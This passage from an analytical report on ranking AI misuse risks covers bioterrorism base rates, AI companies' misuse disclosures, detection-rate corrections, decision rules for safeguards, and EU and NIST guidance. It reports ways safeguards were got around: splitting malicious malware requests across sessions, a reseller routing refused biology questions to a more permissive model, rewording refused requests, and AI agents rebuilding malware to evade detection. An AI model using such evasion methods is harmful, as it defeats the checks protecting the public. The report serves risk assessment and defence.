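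Bleek thinks the cult's bungling explains its failure about as well as the difficulty of the task does, so a more competent group might get further. But he finds that several other obstacles would have remained if the cult had overcome the one that probably stopped it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that similar groups could do far more damage with step-by-step guidance from AI.

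These readings differ on what the cult lacked. Better advice might have corrected some of its technical mistakes, as it might have for the novices in Active Site's trial. However, Bleek reports that the cult released one product even though its own tests on mice had shown no effect, and advice is of limited use to people who ignore the evidence they already have. The argument that AI would transform the threat is therefore stronger for a careful, patient group than for one like Aum, and there is no record of how many careful groups want to carry out such an attack.

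The START database counts Aum's many releases as separate attempts, but they came from the same people making related mistakes, so they are much weaker evidence of difficulty than as many failures by unconnected groups. Counting programmes instead of attempts leaves hardly any data. Bleek knew of only two non-state efforts to make and spread biological agents through the air, Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. Neither killed 100, so Laplace's rule gives the next such effort a one-in-four chance of doing so, compared with one in 30 when counting attempts. With only two failures, the 95% upper bound on the probability is 78%.

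The facts of the Aum Shinrikyo case took a long time to settle. Leitenberg's *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (1999) treated the early accounts as a case study in how misinformation spreads. The first detailed interviews with members about the biological programme apparently came in Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, because a trained person can follow a recipe but growing bacteria takes a feel for the work.

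According to Bleek, Asahara decided that Americans were exaggerating bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons. If so, the cult's failures with bioweapons had led him to distrust the high ranking Western experts gave them.

### Whether new technology breaks the record

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had to decide which past events to count before they could estimate base rates. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute describe disagreements over whether to include only confirmed, successful uses of biological weapons, or also suspected uses, failed attempts and cases where someone would have used a weapon if they could have got one. Most forecasters counted only events that would have answered the question with a "yes", which gave them a base rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons. The exception was the question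 about a state attack that killed at least 1,000 people, for which they could cite Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War.

History was more useful for epidemics in general. Teams usually estimated a 0.3% to 0.35% annual chance that a disease would kill more than 1% of the world's population within five years, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Technology gave them reasons to depart from history in both directions. Most forecasters went lower for natural diseases because vaccines, antibiotics and surveillance have improved. For deliberate attacks, most teams expected technology to enable more people to make a dangerous pathogen, but they disagreed about how hard it would still be. Several people also doubted that attackers would want a weapon they could not aim.

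Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to get from small recorded attacks to large unrecorded ones. They used an earlier finding that the death tolls of chemical and biological terrorism roughly follow a power law:

P(an attack kills at least x people) = x^(−0.5)

An attack that kills ten times as many people is thus about a third as likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and applied the formula to human extinction. For attacks that kill at least 100,000 people, the formula gives a probability of 0.3% a year, the same as the median expert's baseline for human-caused epidemics in the survey by Williams and colleagues.

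The match is probably a coincidence. The formula assumes that every attack kills somebody, but in the main record that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents did. At one deadly attack in 42 years, the estimate falls from 0.3% to less than 0.01%. The original assumption also fits smaller attacks badly. It implies a 10% chance each year of an attack that kills at least 100 people, which would make the chance of seeing none in 35 years only 2.5%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their figures as rough guesses and warn that models based on history leave out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build.

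That warning is fair, but similar ones have been made before. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several prominent Americans predicted after Aum's attacks that there would be a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Over the next 25 years, biotechnology became far cheaper and more widespread, while the number of events in the START database generally fell. Cheaper tools were evidently not enough to make such attacks common. AI could still matter more than those tools did if attackers mainly lack expertise, because it can supply some of that expertise directly.

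*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how an analyst can include such a change. Righetti models epidemics that a lone attacker or very small group starts deliberately. He multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. Where bioterrorism has no precedent, he borrows reference classes from other fields. His baseline is 0.15% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills and also helped with planning, the estimate would rise to about 1%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

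AI multiplies Righetti's estimate by about seven, but the top of his baseline interval is 70 times the bottom. Ranking by marginal risk has the same problem, because a sevenfold increase adds 0.12 percentage points to a baseline of 0.02% and 8.4 points to a baseline of 1.4%. This route's rank therefore depends more on the borrowed base rate than on the effect of AI. Assessments that give only the direction of change help even less. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that attempts and success rates will probably both rise, but it does not estimate by how much, which a ranking requires.

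### Consumer drones

Analysts can also borrow from the history of small camera drones, another general-purpose technology. These drones became cheap and easy to fly in the early 2010s, and people soon worried that terrorists would use them to spread chemical or biological agents. Tin and colleagues still considered this plausible in 2023. They report that in 2017 the Islamic State was using commercial drones for reconnaissance and targeting, and had begun to show interest in using them for chemical or biological attacks.

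Consumer drones have since been misused mostly in more ordinary ways than chemical or biological attacks. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades and other small explosives from drones during the battle for Mosul. Smugglers use drones to fly drugs and phones into prisons, and prisons in England and Wales recorded more than a thousand drone incidents in the year to March 2025. No terrorist group is known to have caused mass casualties by spreading a chemical or biological agent from a consumer drone.

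The largest harm came from armies. Both sides in Ukraine adapted huge numbers of cheap drones, and United Nations monitors found that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians there in January 2025 than any other weapon. A 2019 ranking that considered only criminals and terrorists would have omitted this harm, much as the Lugar Survey's chemical question left out governments.

Smugglers already had drugs and fighters already had grenades. Drones gave them the one thing they lacked, a cheap and accurate way to deliver these over a wall or a front line. A chemical or biological attack also requires an agent, which a drone doesn't provide. By analogy, evaluators should expect the first people to misuse AI to be those who already commit a crime and whose main bottleneck AI removes. This fits the early use of language models in fraud and hacking. But the analogy relies on one technology,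 chosen after its history was known, and it suggests only which misuse comes first, which may not be the most harmful one.

The drone record also has gaps. Prison officers look for drones and report them, but nobody keeps a comparable count of drones that stalkers use to watch their victims. Smuggling may therefore look more common relative to stalking than it is.

### When a record can order two routes

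The ratio of two routes' true rates depends on the recorded counts and on two corrections:

rate of A / rate of B = (cA / cB) × (dB / dA) × (mA / mB)

Here c is the number of recorded events over the same period, d is the share of real events that were recorded, and m is the factor by which AI has changed the true rate since then. The recorded counts put two misuses in the right order if the ratio between the counts is so large that no plausible values of d and m would reverse it.

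Historical counts rank chemical attacks above biological ones, and this order is fairly robust. The START database has about 237 chemical attacks and attempts and 28 biological ones, a ratio of 8.5 to 1. The order would reverse only if chemical attacks were more than 8.5 times as likely to be recorded, if AI increased biological attempts more than 8.5 times as much as chemical ones, or if the two effects combined exceeded that factor. Danzig reached the same order from a different kind of evidence, interviews with cult members. But this order is based on the number of attempts, and a single epidemic could kill more people than every chemical attack in the database. Ranking by expected harm therefore still depends on the estimate for an event with no precedent.

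Records of harm are less reliable than counts of attacks. For the Tokyo subway attack, probably the best-documented case, *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* gives seven deaths and 500 injuries, while Zanders gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. Tin and colleagues report 980 deaths from the START database up to 2020, but Binder gives 546 for a longer period. Binder counts deaths from the agents themselves, so the higher figure may include people killed by explosives in the same attacks.

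The largest distortions come from the rules for what to record. The START database leaves out purely criminal attacks, such as an employee poisoning customers to hurt an employer. Binder's team began a separate database for these and found 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. An evaluator who relied on the original database would have ranked such attacks near the bottom because they were left out. The new database is also biased, with 62% of its events in the United States. Binder thinks this is probably because American court records are easier to obtain. If so, a ranking of countries by these counts would partly reflect how easy their court records are to obtain.

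## Records of misuse detected in use

Rules about what to record also affect the newest source of evidence, the misuse that AI companies detect on their own services. These companies can often read what their users ask for, so they may see an attack while somebody is still preparing it. OpenAI has been able to see such requests since June 2020, when it began giving outside developers access to its text generator GPT-3.

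### What OpenAI had not expected

Before GPT-3, OpenAI focused particularly on influence operations, covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It first aimed its rules and detection tools at misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes code. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company later stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated such uses or not expected them to be so common.

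OpenAI expected people to use GPT-3 to write long misleading texts, as they had done by hand in earlier influence operations, so it limited the length of the model's output. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content, which length limits don't prevent, could be the greater risk.

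Later cases support this revision, at least about the form of the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Philippine marketing company that used ChatGPT to write thousands of political comments, typically ten words or fewer. But none of the comments OpenAI found online had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. OpenAI had corrected its understanding of the route, but the route still wasn't very harmful.

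The 2022 account doesn't break down the hundreds of actors by purpose, so it can't show that medical spam was more common than propaganda. It does show that the original list still had gaps after pre-release research.

### What the companies have caught since

OpenAI's June 2025 report covers ten operations, including fake job applicants, scams, hacking and propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) adds romance scams and a fake service for recovering money lost to fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven areas, including surveillance, biology and conventional weapons. The table shows a few of the operations.

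| Operation | Main use of AI | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scam run from Cambodia (OpenAI) | Writing adverts and messages, running a chatbot | Perhaps thousands of dollars a day, by the scammers' own account |
| Network of more than 20 dating apps (Anthropic) | Playing 4,700 fake people | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| About 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) | Writing and slanting articles | At least 8,913 articles, most with little engagement |
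| Russian espionage (Anthropic) | Phishing, building malware, sorting stolen data | Theft of mail records from at least eight organisations |

In most of these cases, AI made an existing kind of crime easier to commit. Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, but that single operators could break into a network within two or three hours and handle dozens of victims at once. The Russian group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. In the cost model, AI mainly lowers C, the cost of an attack, and Anthropic likewise expects attackers to take on targets that used to be barely worth the effort.

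In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that state-backed hackers used its Gemini model to research targets, fix code and write text, but had not yet developed novel capabilities. By November 2025, the group had found malware that queries a language model while running.

Most of the propaganda had little effect. OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) rates two campaigns, both probably from China, as Category 1. The February report describes a batch of posts generated by one Russian-linked network, some of which received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. Because the same AI wrote them all, OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to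 the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Anthropic also found that genuine reach was widest where state media carried the content.

The main exception came in October 2026, when OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation in Latin America. It was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators ran a fake research centre and forged documents. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

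The high rating applies to the whole operation, though, and AI's share of it seems modest. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Much of the centre's published research was original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. An evaluator who took Category 5 as a measure of marginal risk would attribute the employees' work to AI too.

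The effects of fraud are harder to see than those of propaganda. Anyone can count the likes on a public post, but a scam succeeds in private messages and bank transfers. OpenAI's main evidence about the romance scam was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and the company could not assess how many of the fake job applicants succeeded. The reports therefore provide much better evidence that propaganda failed than of how much fraud succeeded, which matters when ranking the two by documented effect.

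### The few available counts

The most detailed public count concerns hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to sort the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) had used AI to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

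The usual 95% interval around that 6.5% runs from 5.0% to 8.4%, but it covers only chance variation, and the sample wasn't random. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because these had enough detail to classify. That probably favours people who did a lot of work with Claude over people who asked a few harmful questions. Dividing 832 by the number of Claude users would not give a rate of misuse, because Anthropic banned more accounts than these and surely missed others.

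Counting accounts is also a poor way to count attackers. One person in rural Bangladesh who produced fake news used 29 Claude accounts in turn, while one account involved in a biology case was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Counting operations is difficult too, because one operation can follow several misuse routes. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026) describes a Cambodian campaign that combined romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams.

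Trends are also hard to interpret. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their risk score also includes the clarity of the attacker's intent and the potential for harm, so higher scores don't necessarily mean more damage. Phishing became 8.6% less frequent in the same data, but phishers may have moved to another company's model.

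Some counts do not depend on the companies' choices. The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both rely heavily on news reports. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Marchal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, classified about 200 cases from the media. The most common goal, in 27% of cases, was to influence public opinion. This figure partly reflects what journalists cover. They will report a forged video of a president even if it fools nobody, but they rarely report a phishing email, and its victim usually can't tell whether AI wrote it.

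Anthropic also publishes reports on moderation and enforcement for some features of its chatbot, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. Enforcement totals can rise because misuse has grown, or because a company has tightened its rules or hired more investigators.

### From detected cases to actual ones

To estimate a base rate, an analyst needs to know what share of the real cases the company detected. The following figures are invented.

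| Route | Detected cases | Share of real cases detected | Implied real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk political comments | 300 | 60% | 500 |
| Tailored fraud | 40 | 2% | 2,000 |

Political comments outnumber fraud by more than seven to one in the record, but fraud is actually four times as common. The analyst can tell that the order is reversed without knowing the exact detection rates. If there are 500 cases of bulk commenting and the company has detected 40 cases of fraud, fraud is more common whenever the company detects less than 8% of it, because 40 / 0.08 = 500. At a detection rate of 10%, there would be only 400 cases of fraud, and commenting would still rank first.

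The same method gives some idea of how robust the malware figures are. Guru and colleagues recorded malware development about ten times as often as movement inside a network. This order is wrong only if Anthropic was more than ten times as likely to notice, and include in the sample, someone developing malware as someone moving through a network. Such a large difference is possible, because commands inside a victim's network can look like a system administrator's ordinary work.

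Detection rates vary because only some misuse looks harmful in a single request. A Kenyan user's misuse was easy to recognise because the user repeatedly asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would pass for spontaneous public comment. The instructions behind the dating apps looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and the conversations didn't reveal how the operators made their money. Users can also disguise harmful work by dividing it into small tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work this way across several sessions.

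Companies also find more of what they look for. Anthropic's September report treats conventional weapons as a new category of misuse, and the company has since introduced classifiers (automatic filters) to catch more of it. If next year's report contains more weapons cases, the new classifiers could account for some of the increase. Anthropic also selects which cases to publish. It says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found, so one unusual scam might get more space than a thousand ordinary ones.

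A company also can't see what an attacker does after switching to other tools. OpenAI's February report describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, and these suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. If the user had not returned, OpenAI's records would have contained only the refused request.

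Blocked attempts have to be counted separately from completed ones, but that isn't enough to remove the bias in misuse records. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a reseller of AI access that sent a competitor's more permissive model the biology questions Claude would refuse. The reseller also tested its software to make sure these questions never reached Claude. Such requests could disappear from Anthropic's records even if the research hadn't slowed.

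Companies could estimate what they miss with a method that ecologists use to count fish. It requires two separate ways of finding cases:

total cases ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases found by each method, and m is the number found by both. In an invented example, a company's classifiers find 200 operations and tips from outsiders identify 50, of which the classifiers had already found 10. The classifiers caught 10 of the 50, or 20%, so the 200 they found imply a total of about 1,000. Tips from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign, and tips from outside investigators led it to a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

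The estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. If both tend to catch careless operators, m is too large and the estimated total is too low. The estimate also leaves out any operation that neither method could detect.

### Frequency, harm and unused weaknesses

Correcting for detection gives a better estimate of frequency, but ranking by expected harm also requires the damage per case. In the invented example, suppose each commenting campaign costs society $50,000 and each tailored fraud $1,000. Commenting then causes $25 million of harm and fraud $2 million, even though commenting has fewer real cases. If the two costs are swapped, fraud causes $100 million of harm and commenting $0.5 million. The misuse reports contain very little that would help an analyst choose between these figures.

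Hacking has an extra stage between capability and harm, because somebody can discover a weakness that nobody ever uses. Suppose AI makes software flaws easier to find, and the number recorded in a year rises from 50,000 to 100,000, while the share that attackers exploit stays at 2%. (These figures are invented.)

The steady share offers limited reassurance because the number of exploited flaws still doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000, even though 98% of the new discoveries have not led to a known attack. The share would fall if AI mostly helped defenders find obscure flaws that no attacker wanted.

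Even the 2,000 doesn't measure the number of attacks, because criminals might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. They might also exploit some of the new flaws only in later years. Ranking vulnerability discovery as a misuse route by the 100,000 would greatly overstate its use, while looking only at the 2% would miss the growth.

### What the records can correct

Detected misuse is most useful for correcting the list of routes and the description of each one. A single confirmed case proves that somebody is trying a route, whatever the detection rate. OpenAI learned about medical spam this way, and Anthropic's 2025 report of AI-run intrusions showed that the London workshop had underrated such intrusions. Google DeepMind used its 12,000 recorded attempts to help choose which attacks to study. Records can also reveal an unexpected bottleneck. The scammers behind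 the fake recovery service used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets, which a test of persuasive writing would not have measured.

These corrections come late, because no one can detect misuse of a model until attackers have access to it. Apart from one case of copying a model's capabilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The report is therefore evidence about what attackers did with weaker models, under the safeguards of the time.

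For rare and severe routes, the usual finding is that nobody has detected an attempt. If attempts occur at random and a company detects a share d of them, the 95% upper bound on the annual rate after T years without a detection is

attempts per year ≈ 3 / (dT)

This is the rule of three, adjusted for missed cases. If three years of records show no misuse and the detection rate is 10%, there could still be as many as ten attempts a year. The first section's invented mass-harm attack moved from last place to first when its rate rose from 0.001 to 0.1 attempts a year. The bound of ten is a hundred times the top of that range, so an evaluator can't use three clean years to decide where to rank the attack.

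The most dangerous attackers are probably the least likely to be detected. Anthropic observes that an openly stated wish to cause harm often indicates an unsophisticated user, while a capable one can present the same work as ordinary science. A ranking based on detected cases would therefore be biased towards the kinds of misuse that attract careless offenders.

One confirmed attempt would be far more informative than three years with none detected. It would favour a rate of 0.1 a year over 0.001 by almost 100 to 1. The detection rate would hardly matter, because it reduces the chance of seeing an attempt by the same factor under both estimates. But confirming an attempt is difficult. Anthropic's five biology cases include work on chikungunya virus, avian influenza and toxins, but the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. When it searched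 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served either medicine or weapons.

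## Choosing what to test and guard against

The first confirmed attempt at a mass-harm attack may succeed, so evaluators have to choose what to guard against before they see one. They can draw on expert rankings, trials, cost models, historical cases and misuse records, but these often point to different attack routes.

### Combining evidence that disagrees

Some of the disagreement disappears if analysts use each kind of evidence only for the factor it measures. A trial that finds little uplift and a forecast of rising harm can both be right if the forecasters expect more attempts.

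| Factor | Most direct evidence | What the analyst has to correct for |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Misuse records, historical cases | Missed cases, and attackers who switch routes |
| Probability of success | Controlled trials, red-team tests | Untested steps, newer models, active defenders |
| Damage per success | Victim surveys, past losses | Under-reporting, disasters without precedent |

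Cost models help correct the figures for attempts, and expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. An overall expert ranking is useful for checking the result, but including it in the calculation would count some evidence twice, because the experts have usually read the trials and incident reports that the calculation already uses.

If two sources give different estimates of the same factor, the analyst should first check that both were answering the same question. If they were, averaging the estimates can produce a number that nobody believes. When one panel puts the chance of success at 5% and another at 40%, ranking the routes once with each figure is more informative than ranking them with the average, 22.5%.

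The analyst then carries the ranges through to the total. If the errors are independent and log-normal, they combine like this:

σ² = σ²(attempts) + σ²(success) + σ²(damage)

Each σ is a standard deviation on the log scale. Suppose that, for a mass-harm attack, one standard deviation is a factor of 8 for attempts, 2.5 for success and 1.6 for damage. Their product is 32, but the formula gives a combined factor of about 10 because independent errors partly cancel.

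A Monte Carlo simulation like SaferAI's can then record how often each route ranks first. The table shows the result for three routes with independent errors and invented inputs. In this example, fraud is common enough to treat its harm as known.

| Route | Median harm per year | One standard deviation | How often it comes first | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $10 million | None | 71% | $10 million |
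| Intrusion | $5 million | Factor of 2 | 14% | $6.4 million |
| Mass-harm attack | $1 million | Factor of 10 | 15% | $14 million |

A single ordered list would hide most of this. The mass-harm attack ranks last by median harm, but it has the highest expected harm and ranks first in about one round in seven.

The simulation also shows which evidence to collect next, and Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models this way. If a perfect test confirmed the analyst's best guess of the success rate, the mass-harm attack would still rank first in 13% of rounds. If a perfect count confirmed the best guess of the number of attempts, the attack would rank first in 1% of rounds. Evaluators can test the success rate but can't count attempts, so they will probably keep refining their estimate of the success rate, even though it matters less to the ranking.

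When the estimates for several routes share an error, such as a misjudgement of the AI system's capability, the simulation should draw that error once per round and apply it to all of them. Drawing it separately for each route would make the ranking look less certain than it is.

### Expected value and regret

Suppose an evaluator can add only one safeguard, which halves the harm from whichever route it is applied to. Route B causes $10 million of harm a year. Route C causes either $1 million or $100 million, and nobody knows which. (This example is invented and continues through the next two parts of the section.) Regret is the difference between the harm a choice prevents and the harm the best choice would have prevented.

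| Route guarded | Saving if C causes $1 million | Saving if C causes $100 million | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $5 million | $5 million | $45 million |
| C | $0.5 million | $50 million | $4.5 million |

If p is the chance that C causes $100 million, guarding C has the higher expected saving when

0.5(1 − p) + 50p > 5, so p > 1/11, or about 9%

The evaluator therefore only needs to know whether p is above or below 9%, but even that can be impossible to determine. The middle half of forecasters' estimates for a human-caused outbreak spanned a factor of 200, and a range that wide could easily include 9%.

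Minimax regret does not require an estimate of p. It picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is guarding C. This is attractive when nobody can defend a probability, and it suits irreversible disasters. But the rule picks C whenever the high figure is above $19 million, even if the chance of it is one in a billion, so anyone who can add a severe enough scenario can redirect the whole budget.

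A compromise is to consider only probabilities that somebody can defend, then minimise the largest regret in expected savings. If the defensible range for p is 2% to 15%, guarding B could save up to $2.9 million less in expectation than guarding C, while guarding C could save up to $3.5 million less than guarding B. This rule therefore picks B. Raising the upper limit to 20% would increase B's figure to $5.4 million and reverse the choice, so the decision still depends on the evidence about p.

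### When another test is worth its cost

At a 5% chance of the high figure, the evaluator who maximises expected value guards B and saves $5 million. If the evaluator could learn the answer first, the choice would be B 95% of the time and C the other 5%. The value of knowing is the improvement:

0.95 × $5 million + 0.05 × $50 million − $5 million = $2.25 million a year

This is an upper limit on what any test of C is worth. It is highest, at about $4.1 million, when p is 9%, the point where the evaluator is indifferent between the two routes. When p is 1%, it falls to $0.45 million, because the answer would almost always confirm the existing plan. The best route to test is therefore the one where a plausible result would change what the evaluator does, which may not be the route ranked highest or the one with the widest range.

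Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives a positive result 80% of the time if C causes $100 million and 10% of the time if it causes $1 million. A positive result raises p from 5% to 30%, so the evaluator switches to guarding C, while a negative result lowers it to about 1%. The test is worth $1.4 million a year. If it were positive only 15% of the time when the harm is high, a positive result would raise p to just 7%. The evaluator would then guard B whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing.

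Price matters too. A test as expensive as the $1.9 million laboratory trial would pay for itself only if its result stayed useful for about 17 months, and new models appear every few months. An expert study at SaferAI's price of $10,000 would pay for itself if it provided less than 1% of the test's yearly value. This supports starting with cheap evidence, as NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends. Developers first use automated or other inexpensive tests to look for signs that a model lacks a dangerous capability, then pay for more precise measurements if the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk.

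If both routes stay unguarded for six months while the test runs, the evaluator loses $2.5 million of savings on B, which is more than the test is worth in a year. Guarding B in the meantime and moving the safeguard after a positive result avoids most of that loss. Evaluators should wait for the result before choosing only if the interim choice would be hard to undo, as when a company publishes a model's weights. If no available test would change the choice, they should act without more testing.

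### Policies for an uncertain ranking

The evaluator can also guard against both routes instead of picking one. The table below adds two ways to do this to the example. Splitting the effort equally reduces harm by 30% on each route, while a shared safeguard reduces it by 25% on each. All figures in the table are savings per year.

| Policy | If C causes $1 million | If C causes $100 million | Expected, at a 5% chance |
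|---|---|---|---|
| Guard B only | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Guard C only | $0.5 million | $50 million | $3 million |
| Split the effort | $3.3 million | $33 million | $4.8 million |
| Shared safeguard | $2.8 million | $27.5 million | $4 million |

Guarding only the top-ranked route, here B, has the highest expected saving. This policy is easy to explain and audit, and it concentrates scarce specialists on one problem. But it is also the policy most damaged by false precision, because a small error in p can put the whole budget on the wrong route. Attackers who learn the ranking can also switch to another route.

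Splitting the effort costs only $0.2 million in expectation and saves $28 million more than guarding B if C turns out to be severe. This result depends on the assumption that the first half of the effort achieves more than half of the harm reduction. If half the effort cut harm by only 15%, splitting would save $2.4 million. Some tests and safeguards achieve almost nothing below a minimum size. For example, two trials with 40 participants each may both be inconclusive when one trial with 80 would have been conclusive.

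Another policy reserves part of the budget, say a fifth, for routes where one success could kill thousands of people, whatever their rank. The argument for it is that a lack of past incidents can't show that these routes are safe, and that people can't learn from a catastrophe in time to prevent it. The objection is that the size of the reserve is arbitrary and that it takes money from other work. Fraud and synthetic sexual images already harm people every day, and a team that can always point to a possible catastrophe may never work on them. A second reserve for common harms would address this, but would leave less of the budget to allocate by rank.

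The shared safeguard looks poor in the table because the table lists only the routes somebody thought of. If unlisted routes cause another $5 million a year and the safeguard covers them too, its expected saving rises to $5.2 million, the highest of the four. It also leaves attackers fewer unguarded routes to switch to. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* divides current practice into five interventions: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. Access control and monitoring are the natural choices for covering many routes, whereas removing virology papers from the training data would not reduce fraud.

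A single way around a shared safeguard can open every misuse route it covers. NIST warns that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if an adversary rewords the request. Broad controls also burden many legitimate users.

Releasing a model in stages lets a developer revise the ranking before the decision becomes irreversible. The developer gives access to a small group, watches how they use the model, and then widens access or tightens the safeguards. Of the five policies, only this one produces new evidence about use. But the people a developer vets are unlikely to be the attackers it worries about, so it learns little about the number of attempts from a first stage with no incidents. Staging also delays benefits for everyone left out and is useless once another developer releases something equivalent.

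### What the EU and NIST ask for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, covers the most capable models and requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Signatories then look for other risks, using incident data, information about similar models and a list of examples that includes sexual images made without consent.

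The fixed list reserves places for severe routes, since no ranking can remove an item from it. The open search covers fewer common harms than the examples suggest. A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Much fraud and most fake sexual imagery would probably fail the first test, because weaker models are good enough for both. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they expected the obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

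The Code does require signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance and describes it as quantifying both, but the Code doesn't require numbers. A company may answer with a label such as "moderate", or pair "unlikely" with "high" impact. Labels like these can put two risks in the wrong order, as Rozell's example showed, and nobody can score their accuracy afterwards.

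The final decision depends less on probability. For the four listed risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. They apply a safety margin to account for improvements after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. Staged access for vetted users is one suggested safeguard.

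Two further provisions fit the value-of-information argument. A company can skip independent outside evaluation if a model scores no higher than one already judged safe and there is no other reason to expect more risk. This avoids tests that are unlikely to change the decision. Each company must also record in advance any foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for going ahead.

NIST's draft comes closer to ranking misuse routes. Before training a model, developers write a "threat profile" that identifies the attacker, the chain of tasks, the tasks where the model helps and the resulting harm. One capability can have several profiles. In NIST's example, a criminal group and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently. For each profile, the developer estimates likelihood, impact and marginal risk, with numbers if possible. The estimate should account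 for how many attackers there may be and their motives.

The draft covers sexual images of real people and of children alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so it is less likely than the EU Code to neglect common harms. It also suggests that developers compare past risk predictions with what similar models actually did. Few recommendations would do more to improve rankings, since almost none have been checked this way. But the draft's guidance is voluntary, and it has no rule for choosing between profiles once a developer has assessed them. In November 2026 the agency asked for comments on a further draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), due by 22 February 2027.

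### What company frameworks select

A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The listed versions date from April to September 2025, and companies often change their frameworks. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

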